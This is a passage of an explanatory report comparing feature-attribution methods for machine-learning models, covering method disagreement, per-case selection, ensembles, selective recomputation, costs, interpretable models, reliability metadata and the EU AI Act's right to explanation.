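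Dummy explainers, such as a fixed blob, a random map and an edge detector, should appear in the same table as the real methods. They take almost no compute to run. For heart recordings, a procedure that always marks the R-peak is a better choice than an edge detector because it resembles the mistakes that real methods make. A method's stability should count in its favour only if the method clearly beats every dummy on a corruption test and its maps change when the model's weights are randomised. It shouldn't have to beat the dummies on stability, since the fixed blob will be the most stable because it never changes.

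Finally, the user should repeat the comparison on the model and the kind of data they need to explain. A hospital with a finished model can do this with a few hundred of its own recordings, if the supplier gives it enough access to run the attribution methods. It can't retrain the network, so it would have to ask the supplier for the results of any test that requires retraining. If the hospital's ranking differs from the published one, it should rely on its own, provided that the difference between the methods is larger than the uncertainty interval around that difference.

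## Choosing, combining or withholding explanations in practice

Few practitioners seem to run comparisons of this kind. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 25 people from universities and industry, and 14 of them said that explanations from different methods conflicted in their daily work. Seven of the 14 used a personal rule of thumb, such as preferring the newest method or the one that was easiest to implement, and five had no way to decide. These 12 people are the 86% that the paper reports as having an arbitrary strategy or none. The other two suggested measuring faithfulness.

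### How people choose now

Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They mostly compared the top five to ten features, their order and their signs. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against denial in another, and would trust the prediction only with the first explanation. Whether a model seems trustworthy could therefore depend on which method someone runs.

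In the survey, participants compared pairs of explanations for a neural network that predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. The network used seven features, such as age and number of prior crimes. When participants thought that two explanations disagreed, they had to say which one, if either, they would rely on and why. About a third of the reasons concerned the method's reputation, including its theory, its publication date and its supposed stability. In another third, participants said that one explanation matched their intuition better, and in 23% they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

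So robustness influences some choices, but only through a method's reputation, as nobody in the survey had measured it on this network. Reputation can be misleading when the data change. Participants picked KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements where it was an option. That is reasonable with seven features, which can be switched on and off in only 128 ways, but on ECGs with 5,400 inputs KernelSHAP hardly beat a random ordering.

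Disagreement also tends to be worse on larger inputs. For a network that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods ranked fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001 across pixels. The correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP was 0.90, but they scored large patches of the image and work in similar ways.

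Medical researchers have rarely checked their explanations either. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, cites a count of 490 deep learning studies published between 2016 and January 2021, of which 179 included explanations and only one formally measured their quality. Practice may have improved since then. When two maps conflict, the review advises radiologists to look at validation data, report the conflict to the vendor and make their own judgement without deferring to either map. It warns against choosing the map that fits their clinical intuition, since this defeats the purpose of auditing the model.

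### Checking several properties in order

*Visual Analytics for Guiding Feature Attribution Method Selection* (Silva, 2025) proposes choosing a method by checking its explanations first for faithfulness to the model, then for robustness, and finally for helpfulness to users. The last check adds a test with users to Wei and colleagues' screen on averages and consistency. The order makes sense because an unfaithful explanation is not worth testing for robustness or helpfulness.

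Silva also built a software library that displays the scores of competing methods, and tested it with ten participants. The participants reported that the charts gave them enough grounds to pick a method, or a shortlist for a domain expert. This suggests that people feel able to choose with the tool, but it isn't evidence that they choose well. A stronger test would include a dummy explainer among the candidates and count how many participants rejected it.

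The proposed order does not cover cases where two measures of the same property conflict, which Silva lists as an unsolved problem. This gap is serious because Integrated Gradients can rank first or thirteenth for input stability, depending on the measure.

Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024) compared attribution methods on a climate task in *Finding the right XAI method*. They trained two networks to recognise which decade a simulated map of annual temperatures came from, then scored each method against a random explanation on five properties: robustness, faithfulness, response to randomisation, simplicity, and whether the explanation highlights the expected region.

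Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and Gradient × Input were robust, faithful and simple, but did worse on randomisation. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad were about as robust and did better on randomisation, but worse on faithfulness and simplicity. A climate researcher therefore couldn't choose between the two groups on robustness and would have to consider what the explanation is for. Bommer and colleagues also found that some scores depended on the network's architecture, so they recommend evaluating methods for each research task. Architecture-specific recommendations, like those of Kowsar and colleagues, can at best shorten the list of candidates.

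### A different method for each case

If no method is best for every patient, a hospital could choose one for each patient. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, tested this idea on text classifiers. Their rule has four steps:

1. Run six attribution methods on the text.
2. For each method, select the highest-scoring words, up to a fixed share of the text (20% on three datasets and 10% on the fourth).
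3. Mask those words and run the model again.
4. Keep the explanation whose masked words changed the model's output the most.

The chosen explanations were evaluated mainly on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness measures how much the probability of the predicted class falls when the selected words are masked. Sufficiency measures how much of that probability remains when the model sees only the selected words. Higher is better for both. The table compares the rule with the best single method on each dataset.

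| Dataset | Comprehensiveness (best single method / chosen per text) | Sufficiency (best single method / chosen per text) |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.54 / 0.57 | 0.68 / 0.63 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.42 / 0.59 | 0.12 / 0.09 |
| News topics | 0.28 / 0.41 | 0.37 / 0.44 |
| Reports of medical trials | 0.80 / 0.84 | 0.43 / 0.38 |

Choosing an explanation separately for each text improved comprehensiveness on all four datasets. This was almost guaranteed, because the rule picks the explanation with the largest effect when masked, and comprehensiveness measures the effect of masking. In the version of the rule that selects by the fall in the predicted class's probability, the chosen explanation can't score lower than any of the other five on any text. The published results use a different measure of change in the output, but it is similar enough that the rule still favours explanations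 with high comprehensiveness.

The same arithmetic affects another experiment by Chrysostomou and Aletras, who removed one method at a time from the pool and took the resulting fall in comprehensiveness as a sign that the approach works. But the best of five scores can never be higher than the best of six. Adding a procedure that picks words at random would also have kept the score the same or raised it.

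When the corruption is random, as with noise on an ECG, selecting by the test score also favors explanations that happened to get helpful noise. Suppose six methods all have a true score drop of 0.50 on a patient, and the noise makes each measured drop vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest of the six measured drops will average about 0.63. If the analyst corrupts the trace again with fresh noise, the chosen explanation's drop will average 0.50, so the apparent gain of 0.13 disappears.

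Sufficiency is a fairer test because the rule doesn't select for it. The best single method beat the rule on three of the four datasets, but this comparison puts the rule at a disadvantage because nobody knows in advance which single method will be best. Against all six single methods on all four datasets, the rule was significantly more sufficient in 18 of 24 comparisons. The rule seems to be a good way to avoid a bad method, but it is less clear that it finds the best explanation for each case.

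A hospital using such a rule should select with one kind of corruption and evaluate with another. It would also have to accept less stable explanations, because when two methods have nearly equal score drops for a patient, a trivial change in the recording can switch the choice and may change the map completely. The meaning of the maps would also vary from one patient to the next, because a gradient measures a slope while Integrated Gradients divides credit for the output among the inputs.

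### Averaging and voting

An ensemble combines the explanations of several methods into one. *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations* (Xu, Anguita and colleagues, 2026) tested ensembles of ten attribution methods on ordinary photographs and three sets of medical images. Each method ranked small square patches of an image by importance. The researchers either averaged the methods' importance scores or treated their rankings as votes. In a Borda count, for example, a patch gets more points the higher a method ranks it, and the points from all methods are added up.

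Xu and colleagues compared voting by all ten methods with voting by a filtered group. The theory behind these voting rules assumes that each method's ranking is a noisy version of one correct ranking, and that large errors are exponentially rarer than small ones. Nobody knows the correct ranking, so they used the combined ranking in its place. The filtered group was the smallest group of top methods whose distances from the combined ranking fitted the assumed pattern of errors.

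The table shows ResNet-18's accuracy after masking the 20 highest-ranked patches. Lower accuracy is better because it means the patches mattered more. DermaMNIST is a collection of skin photographs.

| Way of combining | ImageNet (all ten methods / filtered group) | DermaMNIST (all ten methods / filtered group) |
|---|---|---|
| None: best single method | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Simple average | 0.37 / not tested | 0.57 / not tested |
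| Borda count | 0.35 / 0.31 | 0.51 / 0.49 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion | 0.37 / 0.30 | 0.53 / 0.48 |
| Schulze method | 0.39 / 0.31 | 0.55 / 0.49 |
| Kemeny–Young method | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.51 / 0.49 |

Simple averaging was worse than the best single method on both datasets. Voting by all ten methods was worse on ImageNet and had mixed results on DermaMNIST. Every filtered group beat the best single method on this score. But on the share of ImageNet predictions that stayed the same after masking, where lower is again better, the best single method scored 0.34 and no ensemble got below 0.37.

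It's also unclear why filtering helped. The filtered groups consist of top methods, so the gain may come from leaving out weak methods and have little to do with the theory. Voting by the best three or four methods, chosen without the statistical test, would have been a useful comparison.

Combining methods didn't reliably make explanations more robust either. Xu and colleagues measured how much the masking result worsened when the explanation came from a noisy copy of the image. When the noise was scattered black and white pixels, the result on DermaMNIST worsened by 0.033 for the best single method and by between 0.063 and 0.131 for the ensembles. With Gaussian noise, the filtered ensembles did better than the best single method.

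The main risk of an ensemble is that several methods make the same mistake. In a hypothetical vote on an ECG, suppose Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP all rank the R-peak first, the T-wave second and the ST segment last, because all three favour tall parts of the trace. SmoothGrad and Occlusion rank the ST segment first, then the R-peak, then the T-wave. If first place earns two points and second place one, the R-peak wins with 8 points, against 4 for the ST segment and 3 for the T-wave, because the vote counts the same error three times.

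Xu and colleagues tested whether independence matters by training models on separate parts of the data before combining their explanations, and found no meaningful difference. Separate training data makes the models more independent but leaves the attribution methods unchanged, so three methods that favour tall signals will still favour them on every model.

A more drastic option is to train the model so that the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control the amount of disagreement during training. This could spare users some confusion, but agreement would then be weaker evidence that an explanation is right, because the developer has trained the model to produce that agreement. The approach also requires a new model, so it can't help a hospital that has already bought one.

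### Recomputing or withholding doubtful explanations

Another approach is to use more computing time only on the cases that need it. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) starts with a fast explainer, a network trained to predict a case's Shapley values in a single pass. The network's explanations are usually adequate but sometimes badly wrong. In one restaurant review that a model classified as negative, the fast explainer missed the words "not amazing", which a slower, more accurate method identified.

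They tested two ways to detect doubtful cases. One is to train 20 copies of the fast explainer from different random starts and measure how much their scores vary for the case at hand. The other is to train a separate network to predict the fast explainer's error. The user decides what share of cases should keep the fast explanation. All the others, which are the ones that look most doubtful, get a new one:

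new explanation = λ × fast explanation + (1 − λ) × sampled explanation

The sampled explanation comes from a slower method such as Shapley value sampling. The weight λ on the fast explanation depends on how doubtful the case is, and the researchers chose it using a separate set of cases. If λ is 0.3 and a word scores 0.20 in the fast explanation and 0.50 in the sampled one, its new score is 0.41.

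Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured error as the mean squared difference from Shapley values computed with far more model evaluations. The table compares all cases with the half that seemed most reliable, before any recomputing.

| Dataset | Error, all cases | Error, least doubtful half |
|---|---|---|
| Incomes (12 features) | 0.014 | below 0.003 |
| Popularity of news articles (58 features) | 0.032 | below 0.025 |
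| Restaurant reviews | 0.11 | below 0.07 |
| Toxic text | 0.032 | below 0.007 |

The warning signals work, though much better on some datasets than on others. Recomputing the explanations for 20% of cases also improved the worst ones. Mixing the fast and sampled explanations mattered because the sampled ones were less accurate on two of the four datasets. On those two datasets, replacing the fast explanations with sampled ones would have increased the error, while mixing them reduced it.

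This is closer to what a clinician needs than a robustness ranking, because it gives a warning about a particular case. However, the warning is about how far an explanation is from the full Shapley values. If those values misrepresent how the model would respond to a small change, an accurate approximation of them will too. The experiments also covered only tables and text, so it isn't known how well the signals would work on ECGs or scans.

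A hospital could also use the warning to withhold an explanation, showing the doctor the diagnosis with a note that no reliable explanation is available. This is probably better than showing a map that is likely to be wrong, but the hospital should count how often it happens for each diagnosis. If most of the withheld explanations are for one rare condition, the doctors treating those patients effectively have no explanation tool.

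### What each option costs

The cost depends mainly on how many times a procedure has to run the model. For an ECG trace of 2,000 values, typical figures are:

| Procedure | Model runs for one patient |
|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | About one forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated Gradients with 50 steps | 50 forward and 50 backward passes |
| SmoothGrad with 50 noisy copies | 50 forward and 50 backward passes |
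| Shapley value sampling with 25 random orders | 50,001 forward passes |
| Exact Shapley values | 2²⁰⁰⁰ forward passes, a number with 603 digits |

Shapley value sampling needs many model runs because it switches on the 2,000 values one at a time for each of the 25 orders. Treating the trace as 100 blocks of 20 values would reduce this to 2,501 runs, but the map would be coarser.

If one run takes a millisecond, 50,001 runs take 50 seconds, which is acceptable for a single patient. Testing the method takes much longer. Explaining 1,500 test patients would take about 21 hours. Measuring input stability with 50 altered copies of each recording would take another 42 minutes per patient, or about 69 hours for 100 patients. DeepLIFT would need only a few seconds to explain the same 5,000 altered recordings.

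A faster method can be better than a slower one. DeepSHAP performed much better than Shapley value sampling on ECGs with a convolutional network, so an analyst with such a network should try the faster methods before Shapley value sampling.

Choosing a method for each case requires running every candidate method, plus one masked run for each. An ensemble also requires running every method, but not the masked runs. In both approaches, Shapley value sampling accounts for nearly all the computation if it is included.

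Selective explanations take little computation to use but a lot to set up. If a hospital recomputes 20% of cases with 12 random orders, it needs an average of about 4,800 runs per patient, compared with 24,001 if every patient gets a sampled explanation. But preparing 10,000 training examples for the fast explainer with the same 12 orders takes 240 million runs, or almost three days at a millisecond each. The hospital would save that many runs only after about 12,500 patients.

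Retraining stability is usually the most expensive property to test, because the developer has to retrain the whole network, perhaps ten times for each diagnosis, as Arends and colleagues did. Testing output-similarity robustness doesn't require retraining the classifier, but training the image generators it needs for 500 chest X-rays, at about three minutes each, would take 25 hours. These are one-off costs for a developer and small compared with the cost of a clinical trial, so expense is a weak reason for not testing a medical product at all, though it's a stronger one for a small lender that updates its model every month.

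### Models that explain themselves

All these options accept that the model is a black box. Some researchers, probably most famously the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, argue that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can understand directly. According to the radiology review, the reasoning is that if explanations produced after the fact can't reliably reconstruct how a model reached its output, they have limited clinical value however intuitive they look, and it would be better to build transparency into the model.

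When a risk score is the larger of two warning signs, attribution methods disagree about how to score each sign, and robustness testing can't settle which answer to show. But a doctor who can read the rule doesn't need the attribution scores. The same is true of a lender who sets each loan at the smaller of two limits.

Researchers increasingly dispute the usual objection that simple models are less accurate, and the review concludes that there is a strong argument for an interpretable model when its performance is comparable. Comparable performance is easier to achieve with a loan application than with a raw ECG. For the ECG, somebody has to decide which measurements, such as the height of the ST segment, go into a readable rule, and a deep network may find useful patterns that nobody thought to measure.

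A readable model also doesn't guarantee better decisions. Krishna and colleagues cite work by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which supposedly interpretable models could make people worse at noticing and correcting the models' mistakes. Interpretable image models that use prototypes justify a diagnosis by showing that part of a scan resembles a stored example, but the stored examples can be misleading, according to the review.

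Post-hoc methods are still useful for auditing black-box models already in hospitals. An auditor who finds that many attribution maps highlight a hospital's metal token has evidence that the model may rely on it, even if a few of the maps are wrong. So the case for interpretable models is strongest when a hospital or bank is choosing which model to buy.

### Reliability information instead of reasons

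Cabitza and Parimbelli (2026), in *Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations*, argue that doctors mainly need to know how far to trust each recommendation. They would replace conventional explanations with calibrated confidence scores, alerts when a patient is unlike the training data, and relevant reference cases. If the confidence scores are calibrated, about 90% of the patients to whom the model gives a 90% probability of ischaemia have it.

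Confidence scores have a major advantage over attribution maps because a hospital can check them against the diagnoses patients eventually get. There is no known correct map to check an attribution map against.

But reliability information can fail to reveal that a model is right for the wrong reason. The pneumonia detector that relies on a metal token could be well calibrated at the hospitals where it was developed, and X-rays from those hospitals wouldn't trigger an alert because they resemble the training data. An attribution map might expose the shortcut. The radiology review warns that a system can't determine whether its own uncertainty estimates are still valid in a new clinical setting, and it treats such estimates as a complement to explanations.

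Reliability information is even less suitable for a rejected loan applicant. Learning that the lender's model was 93% confident doesn't help the applicant decide what to change or whether to appeal.

Disagreement between attribution methods might be a sign that the model's prediction is unreliable. Silva found no correlation between disagreement and either of two measures of explanation quality. But the model often performed much worse on the cases where methods disagreed most, and a first study on two education datasets found a strong correlation between disagreement and model performance. If this holds more widely, a conflict between two methods that take little compute would be a reason to double-check the diagnosis, regardless of which map is right. The evidence so far is limited to tabular data, and a hospital would need to test whether disagreement adds information beyond the model's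 confidence score.

### Whether instability leads to worse decisions

The case for choosing a robust method assumes that unstable explanations harm the people who use them, but direct evidence for this is hard to find. Existing experiments on people mostly concern misleading or persuasive explanations. Krishna and colleagues cite research by Lakkaraju and Bastani on whether misleading explanations can fool experts into deploying a racially biased model. The radiology review cites evidence that explanations can sometimes increase inappropriate trust in a model. Neither finding separates the effect of instability from that of being wrong.

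A doctor who sees the highlighting change sharply between two nearly identical recordings may stop trusting a model that is right, or may examine the trace more carefully and catch an error. A stable map that is wrong would not prompt that check, so it could do more damage. In ordinary use, most doctors would never notice instability, because they see one map per patient.

An experiment could test this by giving two groups of doctors the same cases and the same model diagnoses, some of them wrong. One group would see maps from a stable method, and the other would see maps from an unstable method with similar average faithfulness. Each patient would need at least two recordings so that the doctors could notice a change in the maps. The experiment would measure how often each group accepted a wrong diagnosis or rejected a correct one. A third group with no maps would show whether either kind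 of map helps doctors judge the diagnoses.

### The right to an explanation in the EU

The EU's AI Act gives some people a legal right to an explanation of a decision made using AI. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, have legal or similarly significant effects, and, in the person's view, harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system then has to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Annex III includes systems that assess creditworthiness, so a rejected loan applicant could qualify. The right doesn't cover medical devices, according to the radiology review.

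Article 86 doesn't mention the robustness or faithfulness of explanations, and doesn't require attribution scores. The closest the Act comes is a statement in its preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 171*, that an explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. An applicant could argue that reasons which change whenever the lender reruns its software provide no such basis, but the Act doesn't explicitly require reasons to be stable.

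On the wording alone, the right in Article 86 already applies, although its starting date is not entirely clear. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* lists a general starting date of 2 August 2026 and no delay for Article 86. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed several other provisions, but the law firm Steptoe notes that they left unchanged any date they didn't specifically address.

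However, Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems already in use before that date unless their design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore argue that the applicants it rejects today have no right to an explanation under Article 86, and that applicants will still have none after 2027 if it keeps the same model.
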